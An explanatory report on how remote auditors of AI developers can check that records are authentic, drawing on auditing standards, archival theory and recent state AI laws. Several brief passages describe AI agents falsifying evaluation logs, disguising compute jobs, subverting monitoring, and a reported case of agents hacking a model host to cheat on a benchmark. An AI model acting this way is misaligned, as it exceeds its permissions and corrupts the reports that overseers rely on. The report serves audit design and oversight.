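# Verifying the authenticity of evidence in remote third-party audits of AI developers

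## What a remote auditor of an AI developer receives, and what could be wrong with it

In an audit of an AI developer, people outside the company examine how it manages its models and what it claims about their safety and security. In a remote audit, the auditor gathers some or all of the evidence without being on site. That evidence consists mostly of files, scans, signed approvals, logs and recorded calls, and most of it comes from the developer, which has an interest in the result. Before using any of it to support a finding, the auditor has to work out where each item came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Accountants and archivists have long dealt with this problem, and auditors of AI developers can use their vocabulary and many of their methods.

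An invented case shows the difficulty. A developer launches a new model on 12 March. Company policy forbids a launch until a majority of a five-member safety committee has approved it. An auditor in another country has to confirm that the committee gave its approval in time, and the developer sends four things:

- a two-page memo, scanned to PDF and bearing the date 9 March, according to which the committee reviewed the test results and approved the release;
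- a signature page, scanned separately, with three signatures and no text that ties it to the memo;
- an evaluation log, which is a text file from the company's testing system giving the model version, the tests, the scores and the time of each run;
- a video recording in which the committee's chair describes the meeting to a member of the developer's compliance staff.

The finding depends on several facts, even though nothing here looks wrong. The three people must have signed this memo, not some other document, before 12 March. The tests must have run on the model that the company launched. And nothing can have undone the approval between 9 and 12 March.

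### Four properties that can fail separately

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, defines a record as authentic if one can prove that it is what it purports to be, that the person who purportedly created or sent it did so, and that this happened at the purported time. *Ensuring authenticity and reliability of digital records to support the audit process* (Ngoepe and Mukwevho, 2018), a study of public auditing in South Africa, restates this definition.

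It is better for an auditor to distinguish authenticity from integrity, reliability and completeness, since any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. A record has integrity if it is whole and nobody has altered it without authorisation since its creation. Its reliability is the degree to which one can trust its content as a statement of the facts. A set of records is complete if the developer has left out nothing relevant. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Ngoepe and Mukwevho, for example, at one point count reliability and integrity among the properties on which authenticity depends.

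Suppose the committee did meet on 9 March and approve the release, but nobody wrote anything down. In April an assistant hears that auditors are coming, types up the memo, dates it 9 March and collects the signatures. The account of the meeting is true, nobody has altered the memo since, and no other relevant record exists. The memo is still inauthentic because it was not made on the date it bears, and an auditor who accepts it mistakes a later recollection for a record made at the time.

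The evaluation log could lack integrity. The file did come from the testing system on the stated day, but an engineer deleted some lines of debugging output from the copy before sending it, because he thought they would confuse the reader. The lines had no bearing on the approval, but the auditor cannot know this, because a log with harmless deletions may look exactly like one with the failed tests removed.

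An authentic record can still be unreliable because its contents are false. Suppose the chair and two colleagues did sign the memo on 9 March, and the developer hands over every relevant record unaltered. According to the memo, the committee "reviewed the test results", but its members saw only one slide with a green tick on it. Examining the paper, the file or the signatures will not reveal this, because all of them are genuine.

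Completeness fails if the committee met again on 11 March and withdrew its approval until the engineers had repeated one test, but the developer leaves out the minutes of that meeting. The auditor then reaches the wrong conclusion even though all four items are authentic, unaltered and true. This failure is hard to detect because the auditor has to infer that the missing record exists.

### The kinds of evidence, and who could falsify them

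An auditor of an AI company should ask for the internals of the models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Investigations of incidents draw on similar material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposes to study transcripts, interview employees and look at the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour under investigation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apart from the models themselves, most of the evidence falls into seven kinds.

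| Evidence | What an auditor uses it for | Who could falsify it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | To establish which rules applied on a given date | A careless employee sends today's version instead of the one in force at launch; managers write a stricter version afterwards and backdate it |
| Committee minutes | To establish who decided what, when, and on what information | A secretary acting alone turns a dispute into a consensus; managers produce minutes of a meeting that never took place |
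| Release checklists | To see whether each required step came before the launch | A hurried engineer ticks every box at once; an engineer acting alone ticks a step that he knows he skipped |
| Incident reports | To learn what went wrong and how the company responded | The employee at fault plays the matter down; managers hold the report back; an intruder deletes the traces that its author needed |
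| Evaluation logs | To see which tests ran on which model, and with what scores | An engineer removes failed runs; an intruder or an AI system with write access changes the scores |
| Compute records (which jobs used how much hardware, and when) | To check for undisclosed training runs, and to check that reported tests took place | An engineer mislabels a job; managers book a training run to another project; an AI system disguises its own jobs |
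| Staff interviews | To learn what people did and understood, including things that nobody wrote down | An employee misremembers or lies; managers choose the interviewees and agree on a story with them |

Minutes and compute records go wrong in different ways because they are different kinds of record. Ngoepe and Mukwevho use an archivists' distinction between records that contain human statements, such as e-mails and word-processed documents, and records that a program generates from its input, such as a server's log of who signed in. A spreadsheet combines the two. The auditor has to ask whether the author of a human statement knew the facts and was honest about them, and, for a generated record, whether the program worked properly and who could write to its output.

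The people and systems in the right-hand column differ mainly in how many records they can make consistent with one another. A careless employee doesn't try to, and leaves contradictions that anyone who looks can find. Carelessness is the mildest of these threats and probably the most common. Ngoepe and Mukwevho write that most governmental bodies in South Africa give their auditors inaccurate and unreliable records. They blame poor records management, including the storage of documents on shared drives and local hard disks, where no system prevents later editing.

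An employee acting alone can falsify only some of the relevant records. The secretary in the invented case could retype the memo, but the calendar invitation, the members' inboxes and the testing system would still contain the original information. Comparing records that different people keep is therefore a good defence against one dishonest person.

Comparing a company's internal records and interviews with each other is a poor defence against managers who act together. They can have calendar entries changed, tell system administrators what to export and brief interviewees beforehand. All the internal evidence then agrees, but the agreement proves very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit partly by how well it deals with this threat. They judge that an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only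 at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

Evidence can also be falsified when the developer is honest. An outside intruder who has stolen a model has good reason to remove the traces from the access logs, and the company will then pass the doctored logs to the auditor in good faith. Even an auditor who rightly trusts the company's managers therefore cannot assume that the logs are authentic.

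The newest potential source of falsified records is an AI system with write access to them. Developers use their own models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on the company's computers, and an agent that runs tests or files results may be able to edit those records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already covers similar behavior, since a model that subverts monitoring could also edit the monitoring logs. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

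Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's internal agents recently hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. If an agent obtains the answers to a benchmark and submits them, the log of its score is authentic and intact, but the score is worthless as a measure of what the agent can do. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the agent interfered with the test, as well as whether it tampered with the records.

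### What distance removes

A remote auditor cannot examine the originals. With only a scan of the signature page, the auditor cannot feel the impression of a pen or see whether the page was ever stapled to the memo. For a record created on a computer, the original is the version in the system where it was made, together with its metadata, such as its author, dates and earlier versions. Ngoepe and Mukwevho warn that digital records are at the greatest risk of losing their authenticity when they pass from one system to another, because people can then alter them or separate them from the metadata that would identify them. Every delivery in a remote audit is such a transfer. The memo in the invented case has been through at least two, from word processor to paper and from paper to scan, and each removed information that an examiner would have wanted.

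A remote auditor also misses what an on-site auditor might observe by chance. An auditor who spends a week in the developer's office may notice that the people at the next desk have never heard of the safety committee, or may learn of a particular meeting while chatting with an engineer. On a video call, the time and participants are set in advance, and someone else controls what the camera shows.

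A remote auditor's greatest loss is probably the ability to choose where to look. On site, an auditor who has read one folder can open the next. A remote auditor has to send a request, and an employee of the developer decides what to provide in response. Brundage and colleagues say of audits in general that those at the lower assurance levels rely more on information the company provides. The developer can also control when a test takes place and which model is tested. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often worked on the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the company was about to release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

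Being on site gives an auditor only a limited advantage. An auditor in the developer's offices reads the evaluation log on a screen, just as a remote auditor does. A remote auditor with a live, read-only login to the testing system may well learn more than a visitor who is given a binder in a meeting room. Distance weakens an audit mainly by making the auditor depend on the evidence the developer selects, and a developer can limit an on-site auditor to selected evidence too.

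### Who asks for outside audits

As of December 2026, demand for audits comes from a few state laws, one voluntary agreement and the companies' own promises. The firmest requirement is in Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315, the Act that defines deceptive models, in July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Trump administration strongly opposed any such state law.

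From 1 January 2028, the audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must get access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. A visit brings the auditor closer to the originals, but an auditor who leaves without a copy cannot examine the file more closely later or show anyone else what it contained.

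A large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance with its own safety framework faces a modest civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which would presumably protect a developer whose records an intruder had altered without its knowledge.

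California has chosen to regulate the auditors. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the bill's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits that the law covers. They must meet independence standards and give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. A companion statute, SB 813, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

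The only agreement at the federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who checks whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can still choose its own auditor. After a meeting with officials on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's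 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and have access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

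OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An evaluator who works in the developer's offices and can open any folder an employee can open would have most of what a remote auditor lacks. With the same login but working from elsewhere, an evaluator could choose where to look but would still miss informal conversations with engineers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions.

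## What auditing standards require when a document may not be genuine

Auditors of company accounts also work largely from documents the company gives them, and their professional standards set out what to do when one looks wrong. Traditionally, auditors start from a presumption of authenticity, which lets them accept a record as genuine without testing it unless they have reason to doubt it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), removed this rule from its fraud standard in March 2025 but left it in a more general standard. In August 2026 the board proposed removing it there too.

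International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) take effect in a country when its national body adopts them. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), for instance, adopts them unless it has compelling reasons not to (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Each ISA contains requirements, which an auditor must follow, and application material, which explains the requirements.

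### The presumption and its partial removal

The presumption that documents are genuine used to appear in two auditing standards. ISA 240, the fraud standard, said that without a reason to think otherwise, the auditor "may accept records and documents as genuine". It also required the auditor to investigate any document that looked suspicious. ISA 200, on the overall objectives of an audit, has nearly the same presumption in its application material (paragraph A24). The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2024), the draft of the new fraud standard, summarises the conditions attached to the ISA 200 version. The auditor must still consider how reliable the information is, and must look further if doubts arise.

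The presumption is useful because an audit may involve thousands of documents, most of them genuine, and testing each one would be impractical. In the invented case of the model launched on 12 March, it would let the auditor treat the scanned memo as a record made on 9 March without requesting the word-processor file or phoning the people who signed, unless something about the memo seemed odd.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board deleted the sentence in ISA 240 that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise, but it kept the duty to investigate documents that may not be authentic. Its 2024 draft gave two reasons: critics had objected that the sentence undermined this duty, and ISA 200 already contained the sentence. But auditors have to apply the two standards together, so if the sentence undermines the duty, it still does so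 from ISA 200. The board also wrote that it did not intend the deletion to increase auditors' work on authenticity.

All 16 board members voted for the revised standard, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper that explains the board's decisions. The revised standard applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so an audit of the calendar year 2026 still falls under the old version, even if the auditor does most of the work in 2027.

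The new wording appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the edition for use in Malaysia. Paragraph 22 requires the auditor to investigate further if conditions that come to light during the audit suggest that a record may not be authentic or that someone has changed a document's terms without telling the auditor. But the application material says that auditors need not carry out procedures designed to find such conditions. An auditor who notices nothing suspicious about the memo therefore doesn't have to do any more under the new standard than under the old one.

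### The dispute over the deletion

The 89 responses to the board's draft were sharply divided on this point. Accounting firms and professional bodies mostly wanted to keep the sentence. They feared that removing it and adding the new application material would suggest to readers that auditors now had a wider responsibility for authenticity. They also considered the presumption fundamental to auditing and thought it belonged in the fraud standard.

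Regulators and audit oversight bodies supported the deletion and urged the board to remove the presumption from ISA 200 too, so that auditors would be more sceptical about the records they receive. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB, later took a similar view. The PIOB (2026) notes that some major recent scandals involved auditors who failed to deal properly with falsified documents, and that the public now expects an audit to include some work on that risk.

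The firms had a point that a court or an investor comparing the two versions may well conclude that the board deleted the sentence to change the auditor's duty, even though the board denied it. But the regulators had the better argument about the presumption itself. As long as ISA 200 lets auditors accept documents as genuine by default, the rule will be most useful to auditors who have missed a forgery and need an excuse.

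The board decided that auditors who see nothing wrong should not have to check whether documents are genuine. It also rejected a suggestion that auditors adopt a "suspicious mindset" and declined to add stronger verbs such as "challenge", because it wanted to keep the audit of accounts distinct from a forensic investigation.

The IAASB did remove a second passage that could make auditors too trusting. The passage, in the old standard, mentioned the auditor's past experience of the honesty of a company's management. Some respondents defended it, arguing that it reminded auditors to set their earlier impressions aside. The board said it drew attention away from the circumstances of the current audit. An evaluator who works with the same AI developer on successive models has the same problem, because a good experience with last year's records is weak evidence about this year's.

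### What counts as a reason for doubt

The duty to investigate depends on warning signs, and the new standard gives ten examples of them. A few concern trade documents, such as unusual prices or payment terms on an invoice, but most have a fairly close counterpart in an AI developer's records. The examples in the right-hand column of the table are invented.

| Warning sign in ISA 240 (Revised) | What it could look like in an audit of an AI developer |
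|---|---|
| Serial numbers out of order or repeated | The run numbers in an evaluation log jump from 411 to 415 |
| Information missing that one would expect | A signature page does not name the document it belongs to |
| A style that differs from similar documents from the same source | The minutes of a March meeting use a template that the company introduced in May |
| A new authorised signatory | Someone who has never approved a release before signs the approval |
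| A last edit later than the date on which the document was supposedly final | A policy "in force since January" is a file that someone last edited in April |
| Unexplained changes to a document from outside | One page of a contractor's test report has a different font from the rest |
| Content that is implausible or conflicts with what the auditor knows | According to the log, a test that normally takes two days finished in ten minutes |

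Most of these signs could have innocent explanations. Run numbers may be missing because an engineer cancelled three jobs, and an employee may have opened the old policy in April to correct a spelling mistake. The standard requires the auditor to investigate such signs further, but does not treat them on their own as proof of falsification.

The larger weakness is that a falsified record may show no sign of falsification, especially in a scan. Suppose again that an assistant typed the committee's memo in April and dated it 9 March. The word-processor file would probably contain an April creation date. A scanned PDF would contain an April date too, but so would a PDF of a genuine memo scanned for the auditors that month, so sending a scan removes the one sign that the memo was backdated. The less an auditor can see of a record, the less often the duty to investigate will arise, so a rule of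 this kind gives the weakest protection in a remote audit.

In the invented case, only the signature page comes close to matching an example on the list, because no text connects it to the memo. A careful auditor would treat this as missing information and ask for an explanation. Another auditor might reasonably reply that many honest companies scan signature pages separately.

Warning signs can also come from outside the documents. If people at the company give inconsistent answers, the auditor must investigate, even when all of them are managers. A tip from an employee or a complaint from a former employee may also raise doubts about whether a document is genuine. In an example from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, management makes it hard for auditors to reach records, premises and certain employees. The auditor in charge judges that management may be trying to conceal fraud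 and reminds the team not to accept evidence that is less than persuasive.

This last sign is harder to use in an audit of an AI developer, because developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access to their models and code. The Illinois audit law expressly lets them limit note-taking and copying. An obstacle that would alarm a financial auditor may be an ordinary security rule for these companies. Agreeing on the restrictions before the audit begins would help the auditor notice any added later.

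### What an investigation involves

When an auditor has doubts about a record, the standard's application material suggests questioning management or other employees, seeking confirmation from a third party, bringing in an expert to assess the document, or using software that tests whether it is authentic or intact. The auditor decides which of these to use.

Questioning management takes the least effort of the four, and it may be enough for a careless mistake. If the managers themselves falsified the record, questioning them mainly reveals what the auditor has noticed. The standard acknowledges that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees. Confirmation from a third party avoids this problem when a third party has the information, as a bank does for a customer's balance. It isn't possible for the safety committee's meeting on 9 March, because no outsider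 attended.

The other two methods require skills that an ordinary audit team may lack. The standard requires the partner in charge to determine that the team as a whole has the skills and time to deal with the risk of fraud. The application material lists forensic skills that could help, including interviewing and assessing the authenticity of information. A team that audits an AI developer would presumably also need someone who understands how evaluation logs are produced, since expertise in signatures would not help the team spot a deleted test run.

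If the investigation shows that a record is not authentic, the auditor may conclude that the circumstances point to fraud, which leads to further duties. In the 2024 draft, these included questioning managers at least one level above the people involved, and the board of directors where appropriate, to understand the matter. The duties in the final standard apply even if the fraud later turns out to be too small to affect the accounts. The IAASB reasons that the auditor cannot judge the fraud's importance before understanding it. The auditor does not decide whether anyone has committed fraud in the legal sense.

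A record can be inauthentic without being fraudulent. ISA 240 defines fraud as an intentional act in which one or more individuals use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An assistant who writes a missing memo after the fact may think she is tidying up the files, so whether this is fraud depends on what she and her managers intended. The definition may also not fit an AI agent that rewrites the log of its own test, because it refers to individuals and no person may have intended to deceive anyone. The duty to investigate would still apply by analogy, since the log may not be authentic, but the procedures for fraud might not. An audit standard for AI developers would need to cover such cases, perhaps by requiring the same follow-up whether a person or an AI agent falsified the record.

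### From accepting records to evaluating them

The board has proposed removing the presumption from ISA 200 as part of a wider revision of its rules on evidence, the main one being ISA 500, *Audit Evidence*. It first published a draft revision of ISA 500 in 2022, then paused the project and widened it to cover the standards on responding to risk (ISA 330) and on analytical procedures (ISA 520), in which auditors compare figures with the values they would expect. The board published new drafts of all three standards in August 2026, and the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) gives 15 December as the deadline for responses.

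Existing ISA 500 requires auditors to consider how reliable information is. The draft would require them to evaluate that reliability based on the information's source and one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to support the evaluation by testing the company's controls over the information or performing other procedures. According to the AUASB, auditors would still not need to consider the authenticity of every record.

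Auditors and archivists use "authenticity" and "reliability" differently. In the International Standards on Auditing, authenticity is one aspect of reliability. An auditor considering it may ask whether the stated source produced the information, whether that source had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has altered the information improperly. The third question concerns what records managers would call integrity. An AI auditor who borrows from both fields should therefore say which meaning of "reliable" they are using.

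A revised definition of audit evidence reflects the same change of attitude. Under the existing definition, audit evidence is information that the auditor uses to reach conclusions. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2022) contains a definition under which information becomes evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The 2026 proposals keep this idea. Under the revised definition, the four items that the developer sent about the March launch become evidence only after the auditor has applied such procedures to them, for example by comparing the model version in the log with the version that the company launched.

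Two features of the draft limit what it would achieve. First, it keeps a specific requirement for auditors to evaluate the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information, to the extent necessary, but they must consider its authenticity only if they judge it significant in the circumstances. Company-produced information includes outside information that the company has processed or stored in its own systems, so it would cover most of what an AI developer hands over. Second, the draft adds no documentation requirements, so a reader of the audit file might find it hard to tell how the auditor decided that a record was authentic.

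Even so, under the proposal an auditor could no longer accept a record without examining it just because it had no visible problems, as the old presumption allowed. To accept a thousand log entries without reading each one, the auditor would need some evidence that the log as a whole is reliable, such as a test of who can edit it. This is much closer to what a remote auditor needs, because access rights are often easier to check from a distance than the history of a single file.

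The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards, and the board proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval. On this schedule, they would apply to financial periods that begin from about the spring of 2029. Until then, the presumption remains in ISA 200, unless the board or a national body acts sooner.

### Applying the standards to AI safety claims

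The ISAs apply to audits of historical financial information, and a claim that a safety committee approved a model before launch is not financial information. An auditor of AI safety claims would therefore have to follow these rules only if a law, a professional body or the contract with the developer required it. Otherwise, the auditor can use all or some of them as a guide.

In September 2024, the IAASB extended its work to a non-financial subject when it approved ISSA 5000, a standard for checking companies' sustainability reports. The PIOB sees a heightened risk that companies will misrepresent their sustainability performance, and safety reports by AI developers carry a similar risk. But sustainability assurance is new, and the PIOB expects the standard to need refinement as practitioners start to use it.

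An AI auditor would do well to adopt, as a minimum, the duty to investigate suspicious records. This duty adds no work until a doubt arises, and an audit report that ignored a visible sign of falsification would be worth very little. The auditor should also adopt the principle in ISA 240 that the unavoidable limits of an audit do not excuse reliance on unpersuasive evidence. Distance is one of those limits, so an auditor who could see only a scan should judge whether it is persuasive enough to support the finding, however good the reasons for not providing the original.

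Auditing standards do not require auditors to look for signs of falsification, and in this respect they are a poorer model for audits of AI developers. In a financial audit, many false records eventually conflict with a document held by a bank, customer or supplier. Most of an AI developer's safety records have no such counterpart outside the company, so an auditor who waits for a contradiction may never see one. Auditors would do better to test the authenticity of the few records that a major finding depends on, such as a launch approval, even when nothing looks wrong.

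The ISAs give an AI auditor little help in deciding how much testing is enough. ISA 240 gives examples of warning signs and lists possible responses, but it does not specify how strong a doubt must be before the auditor has to investigate, or what evidence would settle it. The draft of ISA 500 lists authenticity as an attribute of reliable information but leaves the auditor to judge whether it matters in a particular case. One auditor might accept the chair's assurance that the loose signature page belongs to the memo, while another might refuse to rely on the approval until the developer produced the e-mail in which the signatories received the text. A reviewer would have no clear basis in the standards for deciding which of them had done enough.

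## Testing a record through the system that holds it

Auditors who cannot test every record can test the system that holds the records. If a company's document system has logged every change for a year, and no ordinary employee can switch the log off, an auditor has some reason to trust the records the audit team never opens. Researchers from InterPARES Trust, an international project on digital records, turned this idea into a procedure between 2015 and 2018, with the Auditor-General of South Africa as their case study. Ngoepe and Mukwevho wrote the final report.

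The project began because South African public bodies were creating more and more digital records, but auditors often refused to accept them as evidence. The researchers studied the relevant laws and standards, interviewed public auditors, and found no clear criteria for deciding which digital records to accept. They therefore wrote a framework built around a decision tree, with an accompanying checklist.

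Archival science extended authenticity from the record itself to the procedures around it and to its unbroken custody, according to training slides from Indonesia's national archive (ANRI, 2021). An earlier InterPARES project (1999–2002) drew up requirements for assessing and maintaining the authenticity of electronic records, and MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* presents some of its findings. Someone who alters a paper document usually has to scrape or overwrite the ink, but anyone with the right access can rewrite a computer file without leaving a visible trace. It is therefore often more useful to ask who had that access than to examine how the file looks.

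### The decision tree

The auditor first decides what kind of system holds the record:

- A records management system stores finished documents in a form that nobody can alter, and keeps track of how they relate to each other.
- A business system handles daily transactions, such as payroll or orders. Its data change constantly, and it typically holds only the current values. If it has a dedicated records module, that module counts as a records management system.
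- Any other place is an informal system. Examples are shared drives, local hard disks, and collaboration tools that nobody has specifically configured for managing records.

For a records management system or a business system, the auditor tests the system controls or asks the audit team's IT specialists to do so. If the controls are sound, the auditor may presume that the system's records are authentic, but may still test some of them individually if the process is risky. If the controls fail, the auditor must do a substantive test, which means examining the record itself. For an informal system, the auditor assumes that the controls are inadequate and goes straight to the substantive test.

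System controls exist at two levels. General IT controls apply across many programs and include rules on who can log in, change the software or enter the server room. Application controls belong to a single program. For example, one might prevent a release form from moving to "approved" until three committee members have signed in and agreed. Before presuming that a record is authentic, the auditor needs to see that the system identifies each record and everyone who handled it, that the company keeps access rights up to date, and that safeguards prevent alteration and loss. The company must also have specified what form of record each process produces and how people approve it.

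This presumption has a much stronger basis than the one in ISA 200, because the auditor has to test the system first. The controls must also have been working when the document entered the system and afterwards. According to the checklist, documents that entered a system before its controls were in place are not protected by them. An auditor who finds in December that a developer's document system is well run still has to check whether it was well run on 9 March.

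The tree's test for business systems is too weak. It allows an auditor to presume that their records are authentic, just as for a records management system, even though the framework defines business systems as holding data that people can change and typically keeping only the latest values. A release-tracking tool with strong access controls may show that a model is "approved" today without showing whether it was approved before the launch. An auditor should therefore rely on such a tool for past events only if it keeps a history of each change.

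### What the system should know about a document

When someone makes, receives or files a document, a good records system creates a record profile, an electronic form that identifies the document and places it among related ones. The table lists the main fields and what they might contain for the safety committee's memo in the invented case.

| Field | Meaning | Possible entry for the memo |
|---|---|---|
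| Protocol number | The next number in the register of incoming and outgoing records | 412 |
| Date of record | The date that the author put on it | 9 March |
| Date and time of transmission | When it left the office that wrote it | 10 March, 09:02 |
| Date and time of receipt | When it reached the organisation to which it was sent | 10 March, 09:02 |
| Archival date | The date that the records office gave it | 10 March |
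| Author | The person with authority to issue it | Chair of the safety committee |
| Attachments | How many documents came with it | 1 (signature page) |

The profile records the date an author typed separately from the dates when other people or the system handled the document. If an assistant writes the memo in April and dates it 9 March, the register will still give it an April number, between those of two letters that arrived that week. She cannot choose a March number because they are all taken. The profile could also help with the loose signature page. If the memo was registered with that page as its only attachment, the auditor has evidence that the two belonged together by 10 March.

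A March number shows that the memo existed by then, provided that nobody could tamper with the register. An April number is less informative and does not prove that the memo is false, since the committee's secretary may have written it on time and forgotten to file it.

The second thing to examine is the archival bond, the network of relationships between a record and the others from the same activity. The bond forms when someone creates the record, and it depends on the record's function in the group. In archival theory, a document without this bond is not a record. The memo should have links to the meeting invitation, the agenda, the test report the committee discussed and the launch request it approved.

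These links make forgery harder, because a false memo has to be consistent with the records linked to it. Suppose a memo dated before 10 March refers to version 3 of the test report, but the system shows that engineers finished that version on 10 March. Either the memo's date is wrong or somebody has confused two versions of the report, and the auditor knows which documents to ask about.

*Digital diplomatics of records in a government accounting system in Botswana* (Mosweu and Ngoepe, 2020) lists further metadata that a system should keep if auditors are to rely on its records. Some of this metadata establishes a document's identity, such as the names of the people who created it, its subject and its relationship to other documents. The rest concerns integrity: who has handled the document since, who is responsible for keeping it, what technical changes it has undergone and where copies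 exist. The record profile mostly covers identity, so the auditor needs the audit trail to learn what happened to the memo after 10 March.

### The audit trail

An audit trail is a log of what people and programs have done to the documents in a system. Under the framework, every entry must give the date and time of the event and identify the process involved. Entries typically also include the document's identifier and the operator or workstation. The trail should cover changes to stored information and any move between storage devices.

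Nobody should be able to modify the trail. The checklist recommends secure backup copies and write-once media, which let a computer add data but not overwrite it. The company must also keep the trail for at least as long as the records it describes. If a developer keeps its memos for ten years but deletes its logs after ninety days, an auditor who arrives in December can read the March memo but cannot find out who edited it in April.

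Restricting most employees to read-only access is not enough, because some people still need to write to the files. Ngoepe and Mukwevho's checklist includes a warning that it may be impossible to detect alterations by a skilled hacker or anyone with the appropriate privileges unless the system keeps a secure record of read-write access.

Even a complete audit trail may not show who changed a record or what they changed. An entry may show that the account "admin2" replaced the memo at 18:40 on 2 April, but if four people know the password, the auditor can't tell from the entry which of them did it. The auditor also can't tell whether the new file corrected a spelling mistake or reversed the committee's decision unless the system kept the earlier version.

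### Testing the record itself, and the score of 10

For an informal system, or a formal one with poor controls, the checklist has questions about the record itself, which come down to these:

- Can the organisation show who created the information, and when?
- Can it identify or prevent unauthorised changes, and produce readable logs of changes to the content?
- Does someone who opens the record see all the relevant parts, or could they make a decision on part of it without realising that there is more?
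- Does the record have the metadata that South Africa's national archives require? There are 13 elements, including context, relationships, version control and access control.
- Has someone dated the template?
- If the person who signed was standing in for someone else, is there a scanned letter to confirm it?
- Have people completed the information consistently?
- Is there a control over signatures?
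- Is there a process for records that come from outside?

Several of these questions are useful in an audit of an AI developer. For instance, by asking about stand-ins, an auditor would learn if a committee member's deputy had signed the approval without authority to vote.

The auditor then adds up a score, and the record counts as authentic only if the score is higher than 10. Ngoepe and Mukwevho do not explain why they chose 10, nor do they state the maximum score, the weight of each question or how to treat answers marked "not applicable". The relevant part of the form has about 15 lines, so if every "yes" earned one point, a record would need 11 out of about 15. But two of the lines describe dangers, such as a decision based on incomplete information, and a "yes" there should presumably count against the record.

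The larger problem is that the score measures the quality of record-keeping more than the authenticity of a particular record, because most of the questions concern what an organisation can show. Suppose the assistant's backdated memo sits in an excellent records system, with complete metadata and readable logs of who created it and when. The memo would score very well, even though those logs prove that she wrote it in April. A genuine memo on a shared drive would probably fail, since nobody could produce a log of changes.

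Adding points together also lets minor strengths, such as a dated template and consistent formatting, offset a disqualifying defect, such as evidence that somebody replaced the text after the launch. Under the accompanying guidance, auditors should use their judgement after completing the test, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark. Auditors of AI developers should keep the questions, compare each answer with what the record is claimed to be, and ignore the total.

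There is little evidence of how well the checklist works in practice. The researchers tried it at Rand Water, a South African water utility, on 15 November 2017. Their report does not include any results, such as how many records they examined, what scores the records received or whether different auditors agreed. To justify a threshold, they would have needed to test the checklist on records of known origin, including some forgeries, and count how often the score led auditors to the right answer. They concluded that the checklist needed trials at a few more organisations.

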